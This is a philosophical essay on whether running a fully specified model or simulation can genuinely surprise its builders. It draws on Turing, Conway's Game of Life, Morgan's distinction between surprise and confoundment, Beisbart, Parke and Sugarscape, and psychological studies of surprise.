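# Whether running a fully specified model can genuinely surprise its builders

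## What a fully specified model is and why its power to surprise is disputed

A fully specified model is one whose builders have written down every rule and starting condition, so that nothing else affects its output. Scientists use such models to study weather, evolution, markets and the motion of atoms. Usually a computer works out the consequences step by step, which is called simulation, and the results often surprise the builders. This is odd, since the results must follow from what the builders put in. Philosophers disagree about how to understand this surprise. Some compare it with the surprise of a laboratory result, which can show that a theory is wrong. Others think it arises because people are slow at long calculations and had not worked out an answer that was already determined.

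In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon (1996), an economist and a founder of AI research, asked how anyone can learn something new from a simulation. He accepted two familiar sayings, that a simulation is no better than its assumptions and that a computer can do only what its programmers program it to do. He also held that people learn new things from simulations all the time. The difficulty is to see how all three claims can be true.

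### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The dispute is older than the electronic computer. In the early 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She warned readers against exaggerating its powers, writing that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. But she also thought it could help people find things out. She pointed to published calculations of the moon's motion, in which astronomers agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients, as work the engine would do better than human brains.

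More than a century later, the mathematician Alan Turing considered several versions of an objection based on her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One was that a machine can never do anything really new. He thought this hard to pin down, since nobody can be certain that their own original work did not come from something they were taught. He preferred the version that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, because he could answer it from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He also noted that Lovelace had not written "only". She had said that the engine can do what people know how to order, which is weaker than saying that it can do nothing else.

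Turing's own examples do little to support his case. He admitted that his surprises came largely from calculating in a "hurried, slipshod fashion." He would assume that the voltage was the same in two places, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. A critic can reply that a more careful man would have been less surprised.

Turing's diagnosis of the objection is much better. He thought people deny that machines can surprise anyone because they assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Logicians call an idealised reasoner who can do this logically omniscient. Turing said the assumption was useful in many circumstances but false, and that philosophers and mathematicians were particularly prone to forget that it is false. Someone who forgets this will conclude that there is no virtue in merely working out consequences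 from data and general principles.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given one sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number. This challenge differs from the puzzle about fully specified models because the challenger does not know the program's rules, while a model's builders do.

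### A grid with two rules

A small case shows what knowing the rules does and does not give. Take a large sheet of squared paper on which every cell is either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and two lines fix what happens next:

1. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on; otherwise it goes off.
2. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on; otherwise it stays off.

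In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, the rules update all the cells at the same moment. The starting conditions are a list of the cells that are on. A run applies the rules to the starting pattern, then to the pattern that results, and so on. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys holds that code is a simulation only while a machine is running it.

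In a horizontal row of three cells that are on, the middle cell has two neighbours on and stays on. Each end cell has one and turns off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each and turn on. The row has become an upright bar, which turns back into a row at the next step, and the two alternate forever. A row of four becomes, after two steps, a ring of six cells that never changes again. A row of five breaks up and by the sixth step has become four separate bars, each alternating as the row of three did. A row of six grows for a while, splits into two mirror-image clumps, and at the twelfth step has no cells left on.

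Bars, rings and extinction do not appear in the two lines, but the lines entail all three, as anyone can confirm by working through them by hand. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, makes the general point in similar terms. A simulation starts from an initial state and a set of transition rules, and even someone who knows everything about both does not automatically know the later states, which is why people run the simulation.

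This is also the first and easier of Simon's two answers to his own question. He says that correct reasoning is one grand system of tautologies, but "only God can make direct use of that fact". Everyone else has to work out what the premises imply, slowly and with mistakes. His example, which he admits is greatly simplified, is the weather. Physicists already know the local equations of the atmosphere, but they need the computer to work out how a vast number of variables interact.

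Not every model can surprise its builders. Simon recalled the Moniac, a machine in which the economist A. W. Phillips represented a Keynesian economy by flows of liquid. It was useful for teaching, but Simon thought economists could learn nothing from it that they could not readily get from simple equations.

### From the run to the world

Most people who run a simulation want to learn about something other than the simulation. Parke, a philosopher of biology, calls the thing a researcher observes or manipulates the object of study, and the thing the researcher wants to learn about the target. The terms also apply to laboratory work. Richard Lenski's group has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving in flasks since 1988, and Parke describes two inferences from that one object. In one, the target was disease-causing bacteria in nature, which might evolve high mutation rates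 by the mechanism that raised them in three of the flasks. In the other, the target was the stop-and-start pattern of evolution in the fossil record. A mathematician studying the grid may have no target beyond the grid itself, while a biologist who used it to represent a growing colony would have a real colony as the target and would need to justify the comparison.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) uses an example from climate modelling to distinguish three things that come out of a simulation and are easy to confuse. The first is the number the program prints, 0.44. The second is the outcome, which is what the number means in the model, namely that sea level there rises by 0.44 metres over some period. The third is the conclusion scientists may then draw about the real sea, that it would rise by about that much under a certain emissions scenario.

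Each of those steps needs its own defence. Verification means checking that a program correctly computes the intended model, which supports the step from the printed number to the outcome in the model. Validation means checking that the model's behaviour bears on its target, which supports the step from the model to the sea. A program can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose a program updates the grid row by row from the top left, overwriting each cell while later cells still depend on its old value. After one sweep, the row of three becomes a lopsided clump of four cells instead of an upright bar of three. Verification would catch that error, but even a correct program for the grid may have nothing to do with bacteria.

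The clump of four is an artefact, a result that comes from a bug, a numerical method or an arbitrary design choice and not from the features under study. Bugs are the simple case, but artefacts can also arise when no one has made a mistake. The sheet of paper in the example had no edge, but a computer's memory does, and a programmer has to decide what happens there, perhaps treating everything beyond the edge as off or joining the left side to the right. How a pattern behaves when it reaches the edge depends on that decision. The behaviour may well surprise the builders, but they would be wrong to report it as a discovery about Conway's two rules.

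It is hard to tell an artefact from a real consequence because people usually cannot inspect the whole computation. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps on which the result's justification depends. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or follow.

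Beisbart finds the definition unclear, which seems fair. If one divides a computation into a few large steps, a scientist may well know what each step yields, and the opacity disappears. If one divides it into single additions, it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek try to repair the definition by calling a simulation opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand, but Beisbart considers that too narrow. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

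The row of six shows why the mention of understanding matters. Its twelve steps are easy to check by hand, so the run is not opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense. Yet someone can check every step and still not know why six cells die out when five do not. A person may therefore be surprised either because they cannot follow a calculation or because they do not see why it gives the result it does.

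Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, observes that the usual accounts trace opacity to some limitation in the people involved, such as a lack of technical skill, a failure to follow best practice, or human nature itself. He argues that this explanation does not cover every case. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the term beyond simulation, to large language models (the trained networks behind chatbots), on the grounds that neither users nor engineers can survey in real time the steps that lead to an output.

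### Three questions about surprise

The claim that a simulation surprised its builders can mean three things. The mildest is that the builders felt surprised, and testimony like Turing's is decent evidence of that. A stronger claim is that they had good reason to expect a different result. The third is that the builders learned about something beyond the model from the result.

A surprising result need not contradict a well-founded expectation or be informative about the world. A person who has watched rows of three, four and five each leave something on the grid permanently may be startled when the row of six leaves nothing. But three cases are a poor basis for a rule, especially as rows of one and two vanish at the first step. The empty grid also gives no information about bacteria or anything else outside the grid until someone shows that the grid resembles it in the relevant respects.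 Turing's surprise was also real, but it came from a careless assumption about voltages that he had forgotten making. A weather forecast, by contrast, can match what every forecaster expected and still be informative about tomorrow.

Simon's second answer to his puzzle, which bears on the claim about the world beyond the model, is that a simulation can help even when scientists know little about the laws that govern a system's inner parts. They usually care about only a few of the system's properties, and those often depend almost entirely on how the parts fit together rather than on what the parts are. One of his illustrations is John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable components. The theory depends on how often a component fails and how the components connect, not on whether they are relays, transistors or neurons. Where this holds, running a model can bear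 on systems that its builders never described in detail. Whether it holds in a given case must be settled by validation, not by how surprising the output is.

Much of the philosophical argument depends on which of these claims a writer means. The historian of economics Mary Morgan contrasts models, which can only surprise, with experiments, which can also confound, but she allows that modellers are sometimes shocked. *The Argument from Surprise* (Currie 2017) offers an account of surprise that "does not turn on psychology alone". It requires that the results be able to conflict with epistemic expectations, and that those expectations concern a wide set of subjects.

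### How full is a full specification?

The grid is an unusually clear case of a fully specified model. Larger models are fully specified only to a degree, and Parke lists several reasons why a modeller may not know her own model. She may be running someone else's code, or she may have written her own in a high-level language without understanding what happens at the lower levels. Her starting conditions may have features she did not intend. Teams write the largest models, such as climate models, and perhaps no single member understands all the rules and starting conditions.

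In all of these cases the missing information exists in writing, either in a library of routines or in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine. Other influences appear in no text. Actual computers can suffer mechanical or electrical faults, which cause what Turing called errors of functioning. He distinguished these from errors of conclusion, and remarked that the "abstract machines" philosophers like to discuss are by definition incapable of errors of functioning. Simon's account of early time-sharing systems, computers that served many users at once, involves another outside influence. Engineers had designed every part of those machines, but nobody had specified the users. The designers had only fragments of theory to go on, most of their predictions were startlingly inaccurate, and they learned how the systems behaved by building and watching them.

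A report that a model surprised its builders bears on the puzzle only if the result followed from rules they knew. If a faulty chip or an unpredictable user caused the result, the model was not fully specified. If the result came from a routine the builders had inherited and never read, they were in much the same position as the people Turing challenged to guess the next number from his Manchester program without knowing its rules.

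## The argument that experiments can confound while models only surprise

Builders who know every rule of a model still get results they did not expect, even when the machine runs without a fault. The dispute is over whether such a result can unsettle their beliefs as a laboratory result can. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that in economics it cannot. A model may surprise the economist who uses it, but only an experiment can also confound her by giving a result that is "both surprising and unexplainable within the given realm of theory".

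The argument has five steps:

1. An economist who builds a mathematical model knows the resources that went into it.
2. The builder sets the constraints on the model's behaviour, however opaque those constraints may be.
3. In principle, therefore, the builder can trace any result back to the model and explain it in the model's own terms, however unexpected it was.
4. People who take part in an experiment keep some freedom to act in ways that neither the theory nor the rules of the experiment fix in advance.
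5. Only experiments, therefore, can give results that the given theory cannot explain.

Morgan accepts that builders don't foresee everything, since she thinks the point of using a model is to find out what it implies and where its limits lie. But she claims that when a model produces an odd result, the explanation lies somewhere in what the builder wrote, whereas the explanation of an odd experimental result may not be in anything that anyone has written.

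Establishing that a result is confounding usually takes time. When laboratory subjects do something odd, experimental economists first suspect an artefact and change the design to remove it. If the behaviour survives many replications and variations, they try to explain it instead. One of Morgan's examples is cooperation in prisoner's dilemma games, where each player would earn more by defecting, whatever the other did. Another is preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down.

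### Chamberlin's classroom market

Morgan's main example is a set of classroom markets that the economist Edward Chamberlin reported in 1948. He made each participant a buyer or a seller and handed out cards with reservation prices, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. He took these prices from a supply and demand model that the participants had not seen. Buyers and sellers then bargained in pairs. Standard theory predicted that they would trade at the equilibrium, the price and number of sales at which supply and demand balance. But the average price was lower than predicted, and the number of sales was higher.

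A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose four buyers will pay at most $10, $8, $6 and $4, and four sellers will accept no less than $3, $5, $7 and $9. At a single price of $6.50, only the first two buyers and the first two sellers want to trade, so equilibrium theory predicts two sales. But if the $10 buyer meets the $9 seller, the $8 buyer meets the $7 seller, and so on, every pair can agree on a price, resulting in four sales. If each pair splits the difference, the average price is still $6.50. If the buyers haggle a little harder than the sellers, the average is lower.

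Chamberlin let the participants, rather than the cards, determine who met whom and who gave way. Without that freedom, his result could not have conflicted with the theory. The result led him to doubt that there was even a tendency towards equilibrium, a fundamental assumption of microeconomics.

An experimenter can easily remove this freedom when designing the experiment. If Chamberlin had made everyone trade at $6.50 or not at all, the imaginary market would have produced exactly two sales, and he would have learned nothing about whether real bargainers find the equilibrium. Morgan calls this over-taming. When the design and the rules fix everything the participants do, the outcome may still surprise the experimenter, but it cannot confound her. So Morgan wants experimenters to ask where any design leaves room for independent action.

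This warning means that holding a study in a laboratory is not enough, since a badly designed experiment is no better than a model in this respect. Models have a similar fault, which the philosopher of economics Marcel Boumans calls built-in justification. A builder may put so much known behaviour into a model that its later agreement with that behaviour proves little. Morgan adds that builders who do this limit both their surprise and what they can learn.

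### A version for physics

Morgan's talk of freedom does not carry over directly to physics, because a beam of light cannot decide anything in the way a student can decide to hold out for a better price. Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, offers a version that does. He calls a study over-controlled when the assumptions needed to set it up and understand it logically imply the result. This condition concerns logic, not causes, so even in a deterministic world, where the apparatus and the laws of nature together would fix every outcome, a full description of the apparatus would not by itself describe what it was going to do.

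Some experiments seem to fail this test because physicists already know the relevant laws. Beisbart considers a fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, under conditions where the experimenter cannot solve them. She can still let the fluid flow and watch. The equations imply what she will see, but she could run the experiment without ever having heard of them. A programmer needs the equations to simulate the fluid, because the simulation computes its results from them.

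His main illustration is the experiment with which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the earth's motion through the ether, a medium that many physicists of the time believed in. The set-up was complicated and they needed a number of assumptions to interpret the data, but those assumptions did not settle whether the earth moved relative to the ether. Physicists now generally think the experiment refuted the idea that it did. To simulate the experiment instead, a programmer would have to assume, at least implicitly, either that the earth moves through the ether or that it does not. The simulated instrument would then return whatever followed from that assumption, so a programmer who shared the common view of the 1880s would have got a result that agreed with it.

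One might object that programmers often cannot see what their assumptions imply, so the result is as open to them as the result of an experiment. Beisbart replies that a scientist still trusts a simulation's output because she trusts the assumptions and believes that the output follows from them. If she stopped believing that it followed, she would have good reason to distrust it.

He concludes that a simulation, unlike an experiment, cannot by itself refute a set of assumptions about the world. He describes a cosmologist who simulates the formation of galaxies from tiny fluctuations in the early universe. The outcome conflicts with what she knows about the real universe, so she decides that one of her assumptions about the initial conditions was wrong. She has learned something, but only because she could compare the outcome with other knowledge. A simulation may also contradict a rival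 theory, but this counts against the theory only if the model has independent support.

Beisbart makes an exception for purely mathematical theories, and the Game of Life is a good example. Parke (2015), in *Experiments, Simulations, and Lessons from Experimental Evolution*, recalls that Conway did not think a finite pattern could go on producing new cells without limit. In 1970 he offered fifty dollars to anyone who could prove him wrong. The glider gun, a pattern that sends out an endless stream of small travelling patterns, did so. Nobody had to observe anything outside the grid. The two rules implied the opposite of what Conway expected, so over-control did not prevent him from being wrong about his model.

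Beisbart admits that the notion of over-control depends on a distinction that may not be stable enough, between the assumptions a study needs and those the researcher merely happens to hold. One difficult case is a physical system that someone uses to solve equations it is known to obey. Phillips's Moniac was roughly of this kind, since its user needs the equations to interpret what the liquid does. Beisbart suggests that using such a system may not really be an experiment, or that the equations may be needed only for a further inference drawn from it. Either answer is possible, but the case shows that using a material object does not guarantee an open result.

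### Discovering and inferring

The charge of over-control rests on the view that a simulation can be reconstructed as an argument. Beisbart (2012) holds this view in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, and adds that the argument fully captures the simulation's power to give knowledge. The premises describe the initial conditions and the rules, and the conclusion describes the later states. He also holds that running the program executes the argument, relying on the extended mind hypothesis, the idea that a person's thinking can include processes in the devices she uses.

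Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, add a contrast between discovery and inference, which they take to be the only two ways such studies can give knowledge of the world. Discovery requires observing the world. Robert Millikan suspended charged oil drops in an electric field to find the charge of the electron, and Henry Cavendish used a torsion balance to measure the gravitational attraction between lead masses. Both built their apparatus, but what they learned depended on what happened in it. Inference transforms existing knowledge through steps that preserve truth or at least its probability. Beisbart and Norton agree with Simon that inference can still teach people something new.

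Most experiments involve both observation and inference. Millikan observed only a few electrons and had to infer that all the others carried the same charge. On this view, a simulation involves only inference.

Their example is a pendulum. Its angle θ obeys the equation d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ, where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For small swings, a student can replace sin θ with θ and solve the equation on paper, which gives a regular back-and-forth motion, θ(t) = θ_max cos(√(g/L) t), where θ_max is the angle of release. A computer can instead calculate the motion in short steps of time Δt, treating the acceleration as constant during each step. After the first step, the angle is θ_max − ½(g/L) sin θ_max (Δt)². For a pendulum one metre long, released at 0.5 radians, a step of 0.01 seconds reduces the angle to about 0.49977 radians. The computer then repeats the calculation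 from the new angle and speed, as many times as the user wants.

Both methods draw consequences from the same equation. The computer takes simpler, weaker steps but compensates by taking a great many. Both methods also need a check on the approximation. For the stepwise method, one can halve the time step and see how much the answer changes. Beisbart and Norton point out that a sufficiently patient person could follow the entire simulation.

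Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers, seem harder to describe as inference, since nobody infers how a coin will land. Beisbart and Norton estimate π/4, the area of a quarter of a circle of radius one, by averaging √(1 − x²) over random values of x between 0 and 1. Two runs with 100 values gave 0.816 and 0.773, and two with 10,000 values gave 0.785 and 0.787. The true figure is about 0.7854. The random numbers contain no information about circles, and the method works because their effects largely cancel out. The numbers also came from a fixed formula and a chosen starting value, so even these were runs of a fully specified model.

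Beisbart and Norton seem right about where the information in a simulation comes from, but that doesn't mean the result must leave the builder's beliefs unchanged. If a valid argument has a conclusion its author cannot accept, she has to give up one of the premises.

### What counts as the given theory

Morgan shows that the builder can explain a result from the model, and concludes that the given theory can explain it. This last step requires an assumption she does not state, that the theory includes everything in the model.

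Chamberlin's market shows why that is doubtful. A programmer could write a fully specified market in which buyers and sellers with the eight prices above meet in shuffled pairs and split the difference whenever they can. Some runs would give three or four sales instead of two, and she could trace each result to her code. But if she had started with the theory that markets settle at equilibrium, that theory would not explain what she saw.

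French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, also argue that a lot depends on what counts as the given realm of theory. One of their examples is Galileo's thought experiment against Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster. If a light ball is tied to a heavy one, the pair weighs more than the heavy ball alone, so on Aristotle's view it should fall faster. But the light ball should also hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly. If the given theory is Aristotle's, it cannot explain why it is itself false, but if it includes Galileo's whole argument, it already contains the explanation.

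Galileo made no new observation, yet he gave people a reason to look for a different theory. French and Murphy note that this reason was not conclusive. An Aristotelian could reply that the two balls, once tied together, are a single body that falls at the speed proper to its combined weight. French and Murphy reserve "confoundment" for new phenomena and use Currie's term "productive surprise" for the wider class of results that usefully disturb expectations.

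Whether Morgan's conclusion holds depends on what counts as the given theory. If the theory includes everything in the model, a model cannot confound its builder, but that is nearly true by definition. If the theory is what the builder believed about the subject beforehand, the conclusion is false. The second reading fits Morgan's example better, because Chamberlin was startled that his results conflicted with equilibrium theory, not that they conflicted with everything he knew about classrooms. Morgan is still right about an important limit of models. A simulated market can show that haggling in pairs may produce extra sales, but Chamberlin needed human subjects to learn how people bargain.

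Boumans disputes an earlier step, arguing in 2012 that the builders of a model can be as ignorant of it as they are of the world. This counts against any suggestion that builders fully understand their models. However, Morgan had already granted that the constraints may be opaque, and she claims only that the builder could trace the result in principle. A modeller's ignorance of her model also differs from ignorance of the world, because she could in principle remove it by working through what she wrote, though that might take longer than she has. Michelson could not have found out about the ether by rereading his notes.

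### Unexpected behaviours and hidden mechanisms

Parke thinks Morgan's distinction wrongly focuses on researchers' reactions. Surprise and confoundment, as Morgan describes them, both depend on what researchers believe. If such reactions decided what counts as an experiment, the same study could be an experiment for one research group and a simulation for another. Parke admits that nobody can discuss surprise without mentioning what people expected, but she wants to focus as far as possible on what in the object of study causes the surprise, and she distinguishes two sources.

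One kind of surprise is unexpected behaviour that appears during a study. In 2007, physicists were trying to make magnesium-40, a very heavy form of magnesium, by colliding atoms in a particle accelerator. They succeeded, and in the debris they also found aluminium-42, another heavy isotope, which nobody had thought could exist.

In her later work, Parke gives the example of a study by Gentile and colleagues of engineered *E. coli* with a mutation rate 4,500 times the normal one. Established theories predict that a population with a very high mutation rate will decline and go extinct, because random changes are much more likely to damage an organism than to improve it. But these bacteria were still viable after more than 2,500 generations, and the line ended only because the experimenters stopped propagating it.

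The other source is a mechanism that was already in the object without the researcher's knowledge. Barbara McClintock was studying the genetics of colour patterns in maize when she found that the gene regulating a mottled pattern also made chromosomes break. By investigating the breakage, she discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Biologists had believed that their positions were fixed. She published the work in 1951 and won a Nobel Prize in 1983.

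In 2015 Parke widened this second category and renamed it "hidden features". She explained that researchers find these features by following up unexpected behaviour, although such behaviour often comes from just a bug or an artefact.

Parke argues that simulations can behave as unexpectedly as experiments, because knowing the set-up doesn't reveal what will follow in either case. In one of her examples, digital organisms in a program called Avida kept adapting after researchers had tried to prevent it. Morgan can accept this, since she agrees that models surprise people, but the two disagree about hidden mechanisms. Parke thinks that looking for such mechanisms roughly corresponds to what Morgan means by confoundment, and claims that simulations have them too.

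### Sugarscape

Parke's example is Sugarscape, a model that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in 1996, in which agents live on a grid whose cells hold different amounts of sugar. At each step, agents move to the nearest cell with the most sugar in their neighbourhood and use up some sugar to live. These rules produce large-scale patterns that closely resemble those of real societies. Groups of agents move in a structured way, the landscape supports a population of a certain size, a distribution of wealth appears, and agents migrate.

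Epstein expected some people to be unimpressed by this, since migration and inequality are familiar. He answered that the surprise is "the generative sufficiency of the simple local rules", not the patterns themselves. Those rules seem to have little to do with societies. For Parke, this sufficiency is the hidden mechanism, which was in the rules from the beginning but could be discovered only by running the model.

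Sugarscape is a strong case of surprise, but it probably doesn't meet Morgan's standard for confounding, which requires a result that the given theory cannot explain. Epstein was surprised that such simple rules do explain the patterns, at least within the model. McClintock was surprised because she had no explanation. Her chromosomes broke, her theory held that genes stay where they are, and nobody had written down the mechanism she was looking for.

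A result that merely surprises can still prove a belief wrong. Sugarscape is a counterexample to the view that large-scale migration requires agents who plan it or follow complicated rules. Like the glider gun, it refutes a claim of impossibility without any data. But it does not show that real migrations happen this way. Quite different rules might produce the same patterns, and choosing between them would require evidence about actual migrants.

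Parke also concedes part of Morgan's case. Hidden mechanisms can exist at the level of molecules, atoms or individuals, or at the level of a whole population. Sugarscape's are at the population level, and she says that studying a material system arguably puts researchers in a much better position to find those at the lower levels. A maize plant has genes and chromosomes that no experimenter put there, whereas Sugarscape's agents have only the properties that somebody programmed. In 2015 Parke added a counterexample, a simulation that revealed an unknown property of gold, but she thought such cases might arise only where scientists already have a well-developed theory of the target's microscopic structure.

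A milder view is that experiments and simulations differ only in how often they surprise people. The biologist Paul Sniegowski told Parke that surprises do emerge in simulations, but researchers don't expect them because they generally know what went in. In experimental systems, he said, exceptions to the expected result are fairly common. Parke accepts that this may be true in some fields, especially new ones where scientists lack the data to build good simulations, but she sees no grounds for saying it is true of science in general. Neither gives a count of surprises, so the question rests on the experience of people who have done both kinds of work.

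A defender of experiments might also say that McClintock learned about maize, whereas Epstein learned only about Sugarscape. Parke replies that experimenters almost never study their targets directly either. A geneticist who uses fruit flies to learn about heredity in general has to show that the inference is sound, and so does a doctor who tests a drug on a small group of volunteers. Parke allows a few exceptions, such as experiments on a synthetic element that exists for a fraction of a second in one laboratory and, as far as anyone knows, nowhere else.

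This reply is fair, but generalizing from a model is harder than generalizing from an experiment. McClintock had found a mechanism in a real plant and needed to ask how widely it occurred. Someone who wants to use Sugarscape to explain a real migration must first show that the migrants behave at all like the model's agents.

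## Whether such surprise is a matter of psychology or of knowledge

Parke objected that Morgan's distinction depends too much on how researchers react. A harsher critic could say that surprise at a fully specified model is only a reaction. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein took roughly this view of mathematical proof. In a passage that French and Murphy quote, he imagines someone exclaiming that a demonstration has a surprising result, and answers, "If you are surprised, then you have not understood it yet." He thinks people may properly be surprised by how an experiment turns out, but that surprise at the end of a chain of inference shows only that something is still unclear or misunderstood.

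Beisbart and Norton hold that a simulation is a very long chain of inference. If they are right, the remark applies to simulations too, and a builder who is surprised by her own model learns only that she did not understand it.

Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, give an example on which to try this out:

0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + … = 1/89

The digits 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 begin the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The connection to 89 follows from this rule, though it is hard to see at first. Let S be the sum 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + …, whose terms are the Fibonacci numbers, each moved one decimal place further to the right. Because of the rule, S equals its first term plus a copy of S moved one place to the right and another copy moved two places, so S = 0.01 + S/10 + S/100. Multiplying by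 100 gives 100S = 1 + 10S + S, so (100 − 10 − 1)S = 1, and S = 1/89.

Most of the surprise disappears at this point, as Wittgenstein would expect, but that does not make it illegitimate. Baras and Na'aman observe that surprise always undermines itself, because someone surprised by a fact comes to believe it, and it cannot properly surprise her again. The physicists who found aluminium-42 in their debris would not have been astonished to find it there a second time, and nobody concludes that their first reaction was a misunderstanding. The reader of the proof has also learned why the sum comes to 1/89, and she keeps that knowledge after the surprise fades.

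### What makes people rate an outcome as surprising

Wittgenstein's remark is partly a psychological claim that surprise goes with a lack of understanding. Some experimental evidence supports a similar claim. In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, Foster and Keane propose that people judge how surprising an event is by how much mental work it takes to explain it. They call this the metacognitive explanation-based theory, where "metacognitive" refers to people's sense of their own thinking. On this view, Margaret Thatcher's death surprised people less than Michael Jackson's because everyone knew that she was old and ill.

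The participants were students at University College Dublin, who read very short stories and rated the endings from 1 (not surprising) to 7 (very surprising). In one story, a woman swims in the sea, dries herself and notices that her skin has turned red in one version and turquoise in the other. Sunburn explains the red skin, but the turquoise skin has no ready explanation. Across nine stories of this kind, ratings averaged 3.92 for the endings that were easy to explain and 5.73 for the others.

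This result is weak evidence for the theory by itself, because turquoise skin is also far less likely than sunburn, and according to a rival family of theories, people are surprised by whatever they think improbable. A better test keeps the endings the same and varies how much explaining people do. In the same experiment, half the students wrote down an explanation before giving their rating, while the other half answered two simple questions about the story. The students who had explained the endings rated them less surprising, averaging 4.40 against 5.27. A second experiment with different students showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

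A defender of the probability theories can reply that explaining an event makes it seem more likely. This reply does not easily account for a result from Foster and Keane, who asked one group of students for a single explanation of each ending and another group for three. For the easily explained endings, the students who had to find three gave higher surprise ratings (3.75 against 3.17), presumably because finding three explanations was harder. For the odd endings, the number of explanations made almost no difference, perhaps because the ratings were already close to the top of the scale.

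The theory had predicted this pattern, but the evidence is modest, with a gap of about half a point among forty students. The ratings also differ considerably from what scientists experience, because the students said how surprised they *would* be by an ending that somebody else had made up. None of them had committed to a prediction about the ending or spent a year building the thing that produced it.

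Even if the theory is right, I think the experiments cast doubt on using introspection to draw Morgan's distinction between results that surprise and results that confound. One might instead take them as support for the distinction, because her criterion for confoundment also mentions explanation.

Whether a result is confounding in Morgan's sense depends on what the theory can explain. The students' ratings depend instead on how hard a person finds it to think of an explanation, which varies with her knowledge and effort. A programmer who needs a month to trace an odd result to one line of code may be more astonished than a physicist who notices a tiny discrepancy that her theory cannot explain, but only the physicist's result is confounding by Morgan's standard.

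Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that one could have seen an event coming. Foster and Keane cite a 2012 review in which Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs concluded that surprising outcomes increase this bias only when people find a coherent explanation for them. The builders of a fully specified model can often find one eventually, because they can search its rules. If they then say that they should have known all along, this is poor evidence that anyone could have known.

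### Surprising and merely improbable

Baras and Na'aman ask when surprise is fitting, in the way that fear of a dangerous bear is fitting and fear of a butterfly is not, rather than what actually surprises people. They answer that a fact merits a person's surprise if it is both unexpected and significant to her.

An outcome can be improbable without being surprising. John and Lisa Robinson of Tennessee won $533 million in a lottery at odds of 292 million to one, but strangers have no reason to be surprised that it was the Robinsons, since somebody was likely to win and one unknown couple is much like another. Simulations often produce unlikely details of this kind. Someone who fills a large square of Conway's grid at random and runs it for fifty steps could not have guessed the exact arrangement of cells that results, but that arrangement is not surprising.

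A surprising fact also doesn't have to be improbable. In standard probability theory, a mathematical truth has probability 1, and so does anything that follows with certainty from a model's rules and starting conditions. Surprisal, a measure of unexpectedness calculated from probability, would then be zero for every such result. Baras and Na'aman avoid this problem by appealing to expectations instead of probabilities. People are not logically omniscient, so it is often reasonable for them not to expect a consequence of what they already know. What they ought to expect also depends on their training, so a number theorist might have less excuse than most people for being surprised by 1/89.

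This answers Wittgenstein, who treats surprise at a proof as a symptom of poor understanding. On their account, it can be the right response for a reasoner with limited powers. But they do not excuse every failure to predict an outcome. A man who comes home on his birthday and sees all his friends' bicycles outside his building should expect a party in his flat, so if he is astonished to find one, his surprise is not fitting. Turing's mistake about the voltages looks rather like this.

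The significance that a builder's surprise requires can be of several kinds. An unexpected crash on the night before a deadline matters to her personally. A pattern that splits into two perfect mirror images may be striking to look at, which Baras and Na'aman count as aesthetic significance. They also allow for moral significance. Epistemic significance matters most here, and an unexpected fact has it when it gives someone a reason to make significant changes to her beliefs. In their example, Nostradamus turns out to have predicted the Robinsons' win centuries earlier, down to the exact sum. Strangers would now have good reason to be surprised, because they would have to reconsider what human beings can foresee.

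A builder can be right to be surprised by her model's result and still learn nothing about the world from it. Whether she learns anything depends on which beliefs the result gives her reason to change.

### Currie's two conditions

Currie starts from beliefs rather than from the feeling of surprise. His two conditions for productive surprise are that results can conflict with epistemic expectations and that those expectations range widely.

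Epistemic expectations come from what Currie calls explanatory resources, the theories, concepts and findings people use to explain things. Resources differ in range, meaning the variety of things they help to explain. Newton's laws of motion have a very wide range. The rule of thumb that a row of cells on Conway's grid always leaves something behind covers only rows of cells, so when the row of six refuted it, people had no reason to change their minds about anything else. A result that conflicts with resources of wide range gives people reason to revise their ideas about many things besides the object they are studying.

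Both conditions concern what an investigation could find, not how anyone feels about it, so an investigation can satisfy both even if its results turn out to match everything people expected. Likewise, a conflict remains even if the person who found it was too tired or too used to odd results to feel surprised. The feeling can still be a sign that something may need attention.

Currie's account differs from Baras and Na'aman's when someone has a lucky hunch. A modeller might be convinced, for no good reason, that her simulation will contradict the accepted theory, and turn out to be right. Baras and Na'aman would say that she cannot fittingly be surprised, because she expected the result. On Currie's account, the result may still be productively surprising, because it conflicts with the theory that everyone in the field relies on, including her.

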